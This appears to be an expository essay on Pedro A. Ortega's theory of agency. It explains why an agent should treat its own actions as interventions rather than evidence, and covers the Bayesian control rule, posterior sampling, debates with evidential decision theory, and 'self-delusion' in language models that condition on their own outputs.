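# Pedro A. Ortega's view of agency, subjectivity and prediction as foundations for AI

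## What Ortega means by a subject

Pedro A. Ortega is an artificial intelligence researcher who has worked since 2008 on a mathematical account of agency. He holds that an agent is a predictor that predicts its whole future, including its own behaviour, and learns from what the world does. Unlike a pure predictor, it treats its own actions as changes it has made and learns nothing from the mere fact of having made them. Ortega calls such a reasoner, human or machine, a *subject*.

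According to his *CV and Bio*, Ortega trained as a computer engineer at the Universidad de Chile and finished a doctorate in machine learning at Cambridge in 2011. He then held postdoctoral posts in Cambridge, Tübingen, Jerusalem and Philadelphia. From 2016 to 2022 he worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he led the Safety Analysis Team. He was then briefly vice-president of research at Kosen Labs, and in 2023 he founded Daios, a startup in London. As Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, he and Vishal Maini wrote the first post on DeepMind's safety blog. They sorted technical safety problems into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, adopted the same three headings.

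Ortega's list of recent talks includes one to the Oxford AI Society in November 2023, one at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London in September 2024 and one to an Oxford machine learning group in February 2026. The Oxford AI Society talk was on his other main line of work, bounded rationality, which is the study of decision-makers with limited resources. He had already spoken about agency in a 2016 invited talk, *Agency and Causality in Decision Making*. In the abstract, he promises "firm connections" between causality, information theory and game theory, and a way to build adaptive agents out of them.

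### Conditioning and intervening

The predictor in Ortega's theory is Bayesian. Its probabilities are degrees of belief, and it revises them by a fixed rule when evidence comes in.

Suppose two roads lead to a harbour, one along the coast and one over the hills, and every morning an accident blocks one or the other. A visitor doesn't know which, so she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Local drivers listen to the radio and take the open road nine times in ten. The visitor sees a local turn onto the coast road and updates her probabilities by *conditioning* on what she saw, which means applying Bayes' rule. She multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what she saw if that hypothesis were true (9/10 if the coast road is open, 1/10 if it isn't), then rescales the results to add up to one. She now gives a probability of 9/10 to the coast road being open.

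Now suppose no local comes by, and the visitor tosses a coin and takes the coast road. She learns nothing about the accident from her own turn, so her belief should stay at 1/2. She has *intervened*, which means she has set a variable, the road taken, independently of its usual causes, so its value is not evidence about them. The usual notation is do(x).

The location of the accident is a *latent variable*, a quantity that shapes what the visitor sees but that she can't observe. It is also a *confounder*, because it influences both the road a local takes and whether he arrives on time. Confounders make copying risky. If the open road always gets a driver there on time and the blocked one never does, nine in ten of the locals on the coast road arrive on time. A visitor who took that figure as her own prospects would be badly wrong, since a coin toss will get her there on time only half the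 time. Ortega (2024), in *How to translate third-person into first-person?*, gives the general formulas for a choice x, an outcome y and a confounder θ. Slightly rearranged, they are:

P(y | x) = Σ_θ P(θ | x) · P(y | x, θ)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_θ P(θ) · P(y | x, θ)

The two formulas differ only in the weight on θ. An informed driver's choice of x is evidence about θ, so the weight becomes P(θ | x), but when someone chooses x without knowing θ, the weight stays at P(θ). The formulas agree if there is no confounder, or if the learner can already determine the confounder's value from something it observes, as the visitor could with a good radio too.

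### Lacan and the missing piece

Ortega's fullest account of the subject is *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014), an essay he revised in 2015 for *Pattern Recognition Letters*. It compares Bayesian theory with the ideas of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Ortega chose Lacan partly because Lacan treats the subject as something that can be described, and partly because the description is abstract enough to compare with mathematics. On this view, nobody is born with a unified self. A child has to learn that its limbs belong to it, and more generally builds up a separation between an inside (the *I*) and an outside (the *Other*), with the subject as the membrane between them.

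The mathematical side of the comparison is a probability space. It consists of a set of possible states of the world, a collection of yes-or-no questions about them, and a rule that assigns a probability to the answer "yes" for each question. Ortega matches these parts as follows.

| Lacan's term | Meaning, on Ortega's reading | Counterpart in probability theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The real | The unintelligible source of whatever disturbs the subject from outside | The true distribution, from which the state of the world comes |
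| The symbolic | A fixed, language-like network that organises meaning | The probability space |
| The imaginary | The images and concepts that make up the subject's picture of itself and the world | Hypotheses, meaning settings of the latent variables |
| Flow from the Other to the I | What comes in | Observations |
| Flow from the I to the Other | What goes out | Actions |
| *Objet petit a* | An unexpected break in a chain of signs | Causal intervention |

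The last term translates loosely as "object little other" and can be illustrated by a run of consecutive numbers with the 7 missing. A reader will tend to suspect that somebody left it out on purpose, because a broken pattern looks like the work of an agent.

It is also the only entry with no counterpart in standard probability theory. Recognising a break requires comparing the pattern before it with the pattern after it, but a probability space describes only a single, fixed law. For this reason Ortega calls Bayesian theory "almost" an axiomatic theory of the subject. It gives a complete description only of a subject that watches. In *Measure-Theoretic Causality*, a plainer account of the essay on his website, Ortega asks the reader to imagine a robot whose model covers everything that could happen in its life, from its battery cycles to the images on its camera. The robot appears in that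 model, picking up stones and exploring, but only as a character appears in a film. Nothing in the model marks the robot as the cause of what the character does.

Readers who distrust psychoanalysis lose little by ignoring Lacan here, because he plays no part in the axioms or the proofs. Ortega describes these as agnostic about their interpretation, and on his website he tells readers who dislike continental philosophy to skip that part. He concedes that critics have disputed psychoanalysis's standing as a science almost since it began, and that its value as a treatment is controversial. He uses it as a summary of what modern Western culture takes a self to be, which he would otherwise have had to piece together from an enormous literature. He also warns that Lacan is notoriously hard to understand and that his own version relies on secondary authors, so the table is not a guide to Lacan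 scholarship. Some of its comparisons are loose. For example, Lacan's real is supposed to be beyond the subject's comprehension, whereas a true distribution is an ordinary mathematical object that any theorist can write down. The last row fits best, because in both theories the subject afterwards treats the break as its own doing, but an analogy can't establish that actions are interventions.

### A game between the self and the world

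To argue for interventions, Ortega has the subject interpret its experience as a game between two players, *I* (the self) and *W* (the world). *I*'s moves are the subject's actions, and *W*'s moves are its observations. Both players are part of the subject's own model. *W* sees every move and can also move in secret. When it does, *I* knows that *W* has moved and what the options were, but not which one *W* chose, so *I* can't make its own move depend on that choice.

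Ortega compares this to dreaming. A dreamer can talk to a friend and be surprised by the friend's answers, even though the dreamer's own brain composed both sides of the conversation. The brain somehow hides the friend's reasons from the dreamer. Ortega, following Lacan, thinks waking life is the same in this way. The comparison proves nothing about brains, but it shows why *W* must contain information hidden from the subject, since otherwise the subject's model would contain nobody else.

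In an example from an appendix to the essay, urn A, on the left, holds one white ball and three black ones, and urn B, on the right, holds three white and one black. *W* secretly swaps the urns or leaves them alone, with equal probability. *I* then picks an urn, and *W* draws a ball from it. Under the rules, *I* picks the urn on the left with probability 3/4 if *W* did not swap the urns and 1/4 if *W* did.

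*I* can't follow that instruction, since it doesn't know what *W* did. The best it can do is average over the two cases, which gives 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. So *I* in effect tosses a fair coin, and say the coin picks left. If *I* conditions on its pick as if it were an observation, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a swap as

(1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/2) = 1/4.

*I* has lowered its probability of a swap from 1/2 to 1/4 because of its own coin toss, a conclusion that Ortega says "violates common sense". The error comes from using the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, which describe a player who could see the urns, when *I* could not. If *I* instead treats the pick as an intervention, its belief stays at 1/2 until the ball comes out. A black ball then justifies lowering the probability of a swap to 1/4. A subject that counted both the pick and the ball as evidence would arrive at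 1/10.

Ortega concludes that a subject can never learn from its own actions and "only learns from their effects". The Bayesian control rule, which he and Daniel Braun had worked out earlier, turns this principle into a procedure for acting. He later called the mistake of treating one's own actions as evidence "self-delusion".

One might save ordinary conditioning by adding a variable that records whether *I* knows about the swap. Ortega replies that this variable might also be hidden from *I*, which would require another variable, and so on without end. The argument isn't conclusive, since a player can usually tell whether he has seen the urns. Ortega claims only that the resulting series of variables is "conceptually unsatisfactory".

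Ortega prefers to use the information set, a tool that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into game theory in 1944. An information set is a group of positions that a player can't tell apart, so he must choose the same way in all of them. His choice is therefore independent of the hidden move, and an intervention produces the same independence. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind the modern theory of interventions, wanted to describe manipulation, such as an experimenter fixing a dial. Ortega arrives at essentially the same operation by tracking what each player knows.

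### The barometer

In the urn game, treating a pick as an intervention protects the subject from false evidence. It can also let the subject discover something it could never learn by watching alone, as Ortega shows with the example of a barometer.

A visitor from another planet doesn't know whether the weather controls the barometer or the barometer controls the weather, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. In the essay, a low reading usually goes with sun and a high reading with rain, the reverse of a real barometer. The labels don't affect the arithmetic, but they mean that rain is unlikely with a low reading.

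Ortega draws the situation as a probability tree. Each fork settles one fact, and each path from root to tip is a complete history. The first fork settles which hypothesis is true. If the weather controls the barometer, the next fork settles whether it is sunny or rainy, with probability 1/2 each, and the barometer then shows the matching reading with probability 3/4. If the barometer controls the weather, the next fork settles whether the barometer reads low or high, with probability 1/2 each, and the weather then matches it with probability 3/4.

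The visitor might see a low reading and then rain, or push the mercury down to "low" herself and then see rain. Each hypothesis gives these events the following probabilities.

| | If the weather is in control | If the barometer is in control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observes "low", then rain | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| Sets "low", then observes rain | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 |

In the first row the hypotheses do equally well, so the visitor stays at 1/2 for each. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because the two hypotheses give every combination of weather and reading the same probability. In the second row her own hand has fixed the reading, which now has probability 1 under both hypotheses. If the weather is in control it takes no notice of her, and rain remains an even bet. If the barometer is in control, a low reading should have brought sun three times out of four.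 Rain therefore counts against the barometer, and the probability that the weather is in control becomes

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3.

If the sun had come out, the same calculation would have given 2/5. Setting the barometer doesn't by itself favour either hypothesis, so all the learning comes from the weather that follows.

The example is also Ortega's reason for using trees. Researchers on causality usually draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and Pearl's rules define interventions on it. In this example, however, the direction of an arrow is unknown. Ortega points out that if the unknown hypothesis is added as another variable, the result is no longer a standard causal diagram, and the theory has no rules for reasoning with it. A tree can represent both possibilities, because the weather can come before the barometer on some branches and after it on others.

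To intervene on a tree, the subject finds every fork where some branches can still lead to the chosen event and others cannot. It cuts the branches that cannot and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. For "low", the three affected forks are the two barometer forks that follow sun and rain, and the one where the barometer moves first. All other probabilities stay the same. Much of the essay's mathematics defines this operation for trees in general and proves that it makes the chosen event certain and has a unique result, provided the event has some chance at every affected fork. Ortega offers the operation as common ground for existing theories of causality, not to replace them.

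### What makes an event an action

In the story so far, the subject already knows which moves are its own. Ortega notes that decision theory, control theory and artificial intelligence also take the line between actions and observations as given, and that a standard definition of an agent is anything with sensors and effectors. He doubts that the line is so easy to draw, and compares the problem to the one the immune system faces. A body's boundary looks obvious to its owner, but not at the level of molecules, where antibodies have to maintain it by identifying what is foreign. He suggests that interventions similarly tag the events that belong to the self, and that a subject without them would live through a "film with no recognizable protagonist".

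The tag also erases the record of how it was added. The visitor gives "low" and "high" a probability of 1/2 each before she touches the barometer. After she intervenes, but before she updates on anything, "low" has probability 1 and "high" has 0. Ortega describes her as going from undecided to convinced that this was her choice all along, and her new beliefs don't contain enough information to recover the old ones. She can't infer from her present beliefs which events were her actions. Those beliefs show that the reading is independent of the weather, but it could be independent for other reasons.

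Ortega leaves three questions open. What criterion does a subject use to decide that an event is an action, and how arbitrary is that criterion? Does the subject have to learn it, as another Bayesian hypothesis? Does the subject gain anything from distinguishing itself from the world?

His own examples partly answer the third question. A visitor who treated her push on the mercury as an observation would learn nothing from her experiment and still be at 1/2 after the rain, and a player who did the same in the urn game would become far too confident. The first two questions are harder. Ortega remarks that a subject trying to learn which events are its actions could classify an event unambiguously only if none of its hypotheses offered a competing explanation, and a subject with a rich model of the world will nearly always have one that does. Even in a clear case, the subject treats the action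 as its own free choice, although the action comes from decision processes that the subject doesn't directly control. A robot's designer can define whatever goes to the motors as an action, but the essay gives no rule for a subject that must work out for itself which events are its actions.

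## Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

Ortega's rule is that an agent learns only from the effects of its actions. The rule needs defending even when a designer has decided which events count as the agent's actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues argue for it in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), using a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A learner watches many rounds without knowing where the prize is, and builds a model of the prize's location (θ), the box the expert opens (a) and what comes out (o).

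As a spectator, the learner gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert moves. When the expert opens box 1, the learner concludes that the prize is in box 1, and it is right every time.

Now the learner has to play in the expert's place. Its model still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks at random and happens to pick box 1. If it conditions on this pick as it did on the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize. It would have become just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. If it treats the pick as an intervention, it still gives each box a probability of 1/2 and correctly estimates its chance of winning as 1/2.

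The conditioning learner has fallen into *self-delusion*. In the formulas of Ortega and colleagues, the two ways of updating give these beliefs once the box is open:

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) · P(a | θ′) · P(o | θ′, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) · P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) · P(o | θ′, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which drops out under intervention. As in the urn game, this factor describes a player who knows the hidden facts, so it does not apply when the pick is random.

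Suppose a frog jumps out of box 1. The intervening learner concludes that the prize is in box 2. The conditioning learner has already ruled out box 2 by treating its own pick as evidence. The frog now rules out box 1 as well, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero and the learner can't conclude anything.

To intervene, a learner needs to know what causes what, as well as having a table of probabilities. Suppose a host waits for the player's choice and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The record of past rounds would look the same, but a player who picked at random could now be certain that the box held the prize. So an agent can treat its action as evidence about what the action causes, but not about what was already in place when it chose.

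### The Bayesian control rule

An agent that avoids self-delusion still needs a rule for choosing its actions. Ortega and Braun (2008) derive a complete rule in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*. They imagine a designer who doesn't know which of several environments an agent will face but has an expert controller for each. Each environment and its expert form an "operation mode" m, to which the designer assigns a prior probability P(m). The aim is to build a single agent that behaves as much as possible like the right expert for whichever environment it faces.

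Ortega and Braun measure closeness by relative entropy. If events have probabilities p(x) and a model predicts q(x), the relative entropy is Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]. This is the average number of extra bits needed to record the events with a code designed for q, and it is zero only when p and q match. They add up the relative entropy between the agent and the right mode over every action and observation, average over the modes, and look for the agent that minimizes the total.

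The total also involves an average over possible histories, and the result depends on how that average treats actions. In a first attempt, which they call naive, they average over the histories that each expert would produce in its own environment. The best agent is then an ordinary Bayesian mixture of the experts, which updates its beliefs after every action as well as every observation. That agent is deluded because the histories in the average come from experts who know m, whereas the agent's own actions will shape its history without it knowing m.

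Ortega and Braun illustrate the problem with the example of a statistician who observes one data point, simulates a second from her model and gives it to the data source, which produces a third in response. She learns from the first and third points but wouldn't count the second as data, because it only reflects what she already believed.

So in their second attempt they treat every past action as an intervention. The minimisation is then short. For each history, the only part that depends on the agent is a cross-entropy, −Σ p(a) log q(a). Here q is the agent's probability for its next action, and p is the average of the experts' probabilities, weighted by how plausible each mode is after the intervened history. A cross-entropy is smallest when q equals p, so the agent should choose its next action with probability

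P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t) = Σ_m w_m · P(a_{t+1} | m, history),

where the weights are

w_m ∝ P(m) · P(o_1 | m, a_1) · P(o_2 | m, a_1, o_1, a_2) · … · P(o_t | m, a_1, o_1, …, a_t).

This is the *Bayesian control rule*. Past actions still matter, since the world's responses depend on them, but the weights contain no factor for the probability of the actions themselves. Ortega and Braun assume rather than prove that actions are interventions. They base the assumption on examples like the statistician's and build it into the quantity they minimise. The theorem then identifies the one agent that minimises that quantity.

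Instead of computing the sum over modes, the agent can draw one mode at random, with probability w_m, and do what that mode's expert would do. Each action then has exactly the probability given by the formula. This is *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper on drug trials. Thompson suggested giving each of two drugs to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it was the better one. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, point out that most researchers had studied the method as a heuristic, and argue that it follows from probability theory together with the rule about actions. While the agent is unsure, it experiments because it draws different modes at different times, and it settles on one as the evidence favours it.

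The 2008 paper also proves that the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert if the set of modes is finite and two conditions hold. *Boundedness* means that the accumulated evidence against a wrong mode stays within a fixed distance of its expected value, whichever experts' policies the agent has been following. *Consistency* means that if the agent could never tell two modes apart by following the right expert, the experts for those modes end up acting alike. Otherwise the agent could keep switching between those experts forever.

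Ortega and Braun call these conditions mild, but boundedness is demanding if taken literally. Even with repeated coin tosses, the gap between the evidence and its expected value tends to grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. For convergence under broader conditions, Ortega and colleagues also cite a later proof by Jan Leike and others that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal in general environments.

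### A bandit with five arms

A "multi-armed bandit" is a slot machine with several levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. In Ortega and colleagues' example, one of five arms is the best, and each is equally likely to be the best. The best arm pays a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. A learner knows these probabilities but not which arm is best, and must imitate the expert.

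Suppose the agent's first pull pays nothing. Before the pull, the agent gave this arm a 0.20 probability of being the best. If it conditions on the pull, the pulled arm gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the other four gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the probability rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075) = 0.33. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and the probability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08.

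| Belief that the pulled arm is best (0.20 at the start) | Conditioning on the pull | Intervening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a pull with no reward | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| After a pull with a reward | 0.82 | 0.43 |

After a failure, the conditioning learner becomes more confident that the arm it pulled is the best. Conditioning on the pull multiplies that arm's odds against any other arm by six, while conditioning on the missing reward only divides them by three, so the odds double. After five failures in a row on the same arm, this learner would assign a probability of 0.89 to that arm being the best, while the intervening learner would assign about 0.001.

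Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. One conditioning run settled on arm 3 after two pulls and never left it, although it collected only five rewards. Another settled mostly on arm 2, and the third found arm 1 early and stayed there. The intervening runs tried more arms at first and then chose arm 1 for nine, eight and eight of their last ten pulls.

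Three runs per method illustrate the effect but are too few to measure it. Some of the streaks are also surprisingly long. A learner that imitates this expert never chooses any arm with probability above 0.6, so eighteen identical pulls in a row should happen at most about once in ten thousand attempts. The printed runs may therefore not follow the stated probabilities exactly, but the calculation for a single pull doesn't depend on those runs.

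### Actions as inputs

Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning (training by reward) have long avoided this mistake without any theory of causality. In those fields, the probabilistic model doesn't include the agent, and an action is an input that selects which distribution the next observation comes from. The model contains no P(a | θ), so the standard update already treats actions as interventions. Ortega and Braun raise the same objection to their own rule and reply that it is compatible with this practice. Someone who has decided on a policy gives that policy a probability of 1, and conditioning and intervening then give the same result.

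*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) specifies when the extra factor is harmless. If the agent's policy has no access to the hidden task, then given the same history it chooses each action with the same probability whatever the task is. P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. The factor distorts the inference only when the model's action probabilities vary with something the agent can't see. Suwandi warns that this can happen with recorded demonstrations if the demonstrator used information about the task that is missing from the record.

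Engineers' calculations had been correct for decades without Ortega's rule, because the rule is needed only when a model predicts actions and has learned to predict them from somebody better informed. Few people built agents this way in 2008, but developers now train language models on human text in a similar way.

### Sampling is not planning

Accepting Ortega's account of what an agent should believe doesn't require accepting his account of how it should act. A Bayes-optimal agent considers every possible future, including what it would learn from each action, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Posterior sampling doesn't look ahead this way, and Ortega and Braun give an example where the difference is very large.

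In one environment, an agent gets a reward only after k consecutive A's, and any B sends it back to the start. The other environment swaps the roles of A and B. A planner can identify its environment by choosing A k times in a row. The Bayesian control rule redraws its mode at every step. Until a reward arrives, it has no evidence about which environment it is in, so it keeps choosing A and B with equal probability. It needs about 2^k steps to produce a long enough streak by chance, which for k = 20 is about a million steps, compared with twenty for the planner.

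The agent's beliefs are correct throughout this example, but it lacks persistence. Ortega and Braun suggest that it could keep the same mode for several steps at a time, but note that this can also fail when the environment changes.

The gap is smaller in less contrived problems. Ortega and Braun tested their control rule on ten-armed bandits against Gittins indices, a method that solves such problems optimally under certain assumptions. In results averaged over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each, the Gittins method did much better at first, but the two methods performed essentially the same by the end. The control rule also avoided the several hours of advance computation that the Gittins method required.

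In their 2013 paper, too, Ortega and Braun defend posterior sampling mainly on the grounds that exact planning takes too much computation. The number of histories an exact planner must consider grows exponentially with how far it looks ahead. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations, looking ten steps ahead means considering 10^20 histories. The planner must also commit to a full policy before it has any evidence that its model is adequate. These are good reasons to use posterior sampling as an approximation, but they don't make it the better policy when exact planning is feasible. They are also irrelevant to self-delusion, since a standard Bayes-optimal planner doesn't count its own actions as evidence either.

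### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, challenge the rule that an agent should not treat its own actions as evidence. Their agents deliberately update on their own actions. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including the agent's own policy, its surroundings and any other agents in them. The agent predicts what it will do and what it will see, and applies Bayes' rule to both. When it compares possible actions, it considers what each one would reveal about the universe it lives in. Philosophers call this way of choosing *evidential decision theory*. Its rival, *causal decision theory*, treats the choice as an intervention.

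The case for this approach rests on situations like the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that assigns a fixed probability p to its twin cooperating expects 2p from cooperating and 1 + 2p from defecting, so it defects. But the twin runs the same program, so it will make the same choice. An agent that takes this into account compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

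Much of this is compatible with Ortega's view. His agents also predict their own actions, because the Bayesian control rule is a probability distribution over the next action. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if their Bayes-optimal agent's prior treats its policy and its environment as independent, the agent is equivalent to a conventional one that learns about the environment only from observations, and it learns only about itself from its own actions.

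The conflict begins when the prior links the agent to its environment, for example because another agent may be running the same program. The agent's decision to cooperate then makes it more likely that the other will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues accept that an agent truly separate from what it models is right to treat its actions as interventions. For an agent that is part of the world it models, they call this "artificial and actively detrimental" because it discards real evidence. Ortega and Braun wrote in 2013 that "Past actions do not provide any information about the environment". Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, still holds that actions are "interventions, not evidence".

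The prize-or-frog problem doesn't settle this dispute. Self-delusion arises there because P(a | θ) describes an informed expert, while an uninformed learner makes the choice. In the twin case, the corresponding factor describes the agent itself, and its twin's move is correlated with its own. If the agent's hypotheses about its own policy are accurate, it can update on its actions without deluding itself.

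A defender of Ortega could reply by changing the causal model, as with the host who places the prize after the choice. If a single decision causes both twins' moves, then intervening on that decision changes both. Meulemans and colleagues discuss *functional decision theory*, which works along these lines. They object that it depends on what would have happened if a fixed program had given a different output, and that nobody has yet defined this precisely in mathematical terms.

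Their own approach guarantees accurate prediction only if the agent's prior gives some probability to the true universe, which contains the agent and all its reasoning. They construct priors that meet this condition but expect practical approximations of the resulting agents, which are incomputable, to violate it. Suwandi cites a related warning from Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter that predictions about the world from a universal model of actions and observations together may lack the guarantees of a model of the environment alone.

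An agent that learns from its own actions can also get stuck in a bad policy. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make it look like the best one. The agent might believe that any departure from its habits would be evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then never departs from them and never finds out that it was wrong. A conventional agent can get stuck too if it has false beliefs about what a new action would cause, but it wouldn't treat the deviation itself as evidence of low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues want to explore posterior sampling as a remedy, though they caution that random exploration can be unsafe.

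They also defend conditioning on practical grounds, since today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. This argument is weaker than the one about twins. When such a model has learned from people who knew things it can't observe, its action probabilities describe those people, and conditioning on its own output brings back the problem of the frog.

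## What goes wrong when a predictor is made to act

Self-delusion can only arise in a model that infers hidden facts from what people do. Language models learn to do this in training, without being explicitly programmed to, and much of their usefulness depends on it.

### How training produces Bayesian prediction

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains the process with examples such as coin tossing. Suppose every training sequence comes from a new coin, whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A network with memory sees the tosses one at a time and predicts the next. Its penalty is the *log-loss*, −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the actual result. The trainer never reveals the bias.

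Now take all the training sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, heads. Most of them come from coins that favour heads, and the next toss is heads in two thirds of them. The average log-loss is lowest when the network's prediction matches that frequency. Two thirds is also what Bayes' rule gives for a coin of unknown bias after three heads in four tosses. The network doesn't have to work through Bayes' rule, because the way the trainer samples the data has already built the answer into the frequencies. For any family of tasks θ, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is

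π(x_t | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(x_t | θ, past).

After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network adapts to each new coin through its memory alone. The memory only has to store the number of heads and tails. When Ortega and his co-authors plotted the memory states of a small trained network, they formed a grid much like the one these two counts would form.

The result holds if the network is large enough to represent the solution, training comes close to the minimum, and the tasks it later meets are of the kinds it trained on. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested it on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits whose optimal behaviour they could calculate. Small recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, although on the bandits they learned from reward rather than log-loss. The researchers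 could also translate the networks' memory states into those of the optimal agents with little error, but this is weaker evidence because the states of untrained networks often translated about as well.

Language models are much larger, and no one can calculate the optimal prediction for ordinary text, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. It is a natural one because each document has an author with a purpose and some knowledge, and a model that infers these from the opening paragraphs will predict the rest better. This inference becomes a problem when the model wrote some of those paragraphs itself.

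### Four words of a conversation

Ortega and colleagues show the problem in their 2021 report with a sequence of four words. A user supplies x₁, the model generates x₂, the user supplies x₃, and the model must predict x₄. Here θ is whatever the people who wrote the training text knew or intended but the text doesn't show. The two ways of updating give

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

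P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

As in the prize-or-frog problem, the formulas differ only in the factor for the model's own choice, here P(x₂ | θ, x₁).

In an invented example, a restaurant serves either cheeseburgers or tacos, with equal probability. A model that can't see the menu has learned from staff who name the right dish 19 times in 20. Asked what the restaurant serves, the model picks "cheeseburgers" at random. A customer who is right nine times in ten replies that it's tacos. The probability of cheeseburgers is then 0.68 if the model conditions on its own answer, compared with 0.10 if it treats the answer as an intervention.

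The 2021 report opens with an imagined conversation of this kind, in which a fast-food assistant accepts the correction to tacos but goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. The formulas explain why an assistant would stick to its first answer better than they explain why it would return to that answer after accepting a correction. Once the assistant has also said "tacos", conditioning on that second answer cancels the effect of the first, and the probability of cheeseburgers falls back to 0.10.

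The same error can get into training data. If a model's output ends up on the web and developers retrain the model on it, the model learns from its own guesses as if informed people had written them, which reinforces whatever biases produced those guesses.

The problem can also come from the way a user asks for success. Some systems condition a model on a desired result, such as a high score, and then take the action the model predicts. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the goal is itself an action, so it provides no evidence about hidden facts. A poker player who reasoned from "I win this hand" would infer that her opponent held weak cards, and would bet accordingly.

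However, they expect the problem to have little effect on many applications, because the observations reveal θ, as they would if the menu were in the prompt. The danger arises when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect better ones.

### Teaching a learner through its own actions

A trained network has no setting that changes conditioning into intervening, so Ortega and colleagues change what it trains on. At the start of each run, the trainer draws a task θ and shows it to an expert but not to the learner. Each round then has four steps.

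1. The learner gives a probability to each action that the expert might take next.
2. The learner draws its own action from those probabilities, and this action enters the history.
3. The expert reveals what it would have done at this point. The learner pays the log-loss on that action, which the trainer then discards.
4. The learner predicts the next observation, the environment responds to the learner's action, and the learner pays the log-loss on the response.

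The third step is *counterfactual teaching*, because the trainer computes the learner's loss on an action that nobody took. The fourth is *factual teaching*. The trainer also has to stop the error signal from flowing back through the sampled action, since the learner must treat that action as fixed once taken.

An ordinary log-loss now produces the right policy. The learner chose its past actions without seeing θ, so those actions give no false evidence about θ in the training data, and the prediction that minimizes the loss is the one the Bayesian control rule prescribes. The 2019 report used an early version of this scheme that scored the learner against the expert's full set of probabilities instead of a single action.

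In conversation, the scheme requires a model to learn many more possible histories. Either party might write any given word, so the model needs to learn each word both as an observation and as an intervention. Three binary symbols then have 4³ = 64 possible histories instead of 8.

An older algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), also lets a learner act and has an expert label the actions it should have taken, but it addresses a different problem. A learner that copies an expert imperfectly drifts into situations the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow. DAgger supplies those examples. A learner that predicted the expert perfectly would have little need of them. Self-delusion would remain even with perfect prediction and unlimited data, because it results from what the learner can't observe.

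Both methods need an expert who can answer questions during training. Most of the available data consists of recordings, which can't replace the expert. If the expert in a recording turned left and the learner, replaying it, turns right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after a right turn or what the expert would have done next. The trainer could switch to another recording that begins with a right turn, but the expert in that one may have turned right because the hidden facts were different. Even a collection containing every possible sequence doesn't solve this problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the trainer has to add assumptions about the hidden variable, and in 2021 they described how to do so as an open question.

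### Imitating someone who knows more

Swamy and colleagues (2022) took up the question in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, which describes a *latching effect* in bandit problems. A learner trained only on recordings of an expert can pick an arm at random and repeat it forever, doing no better than chance, while one trained on histories produced by its own actions matches the expert.

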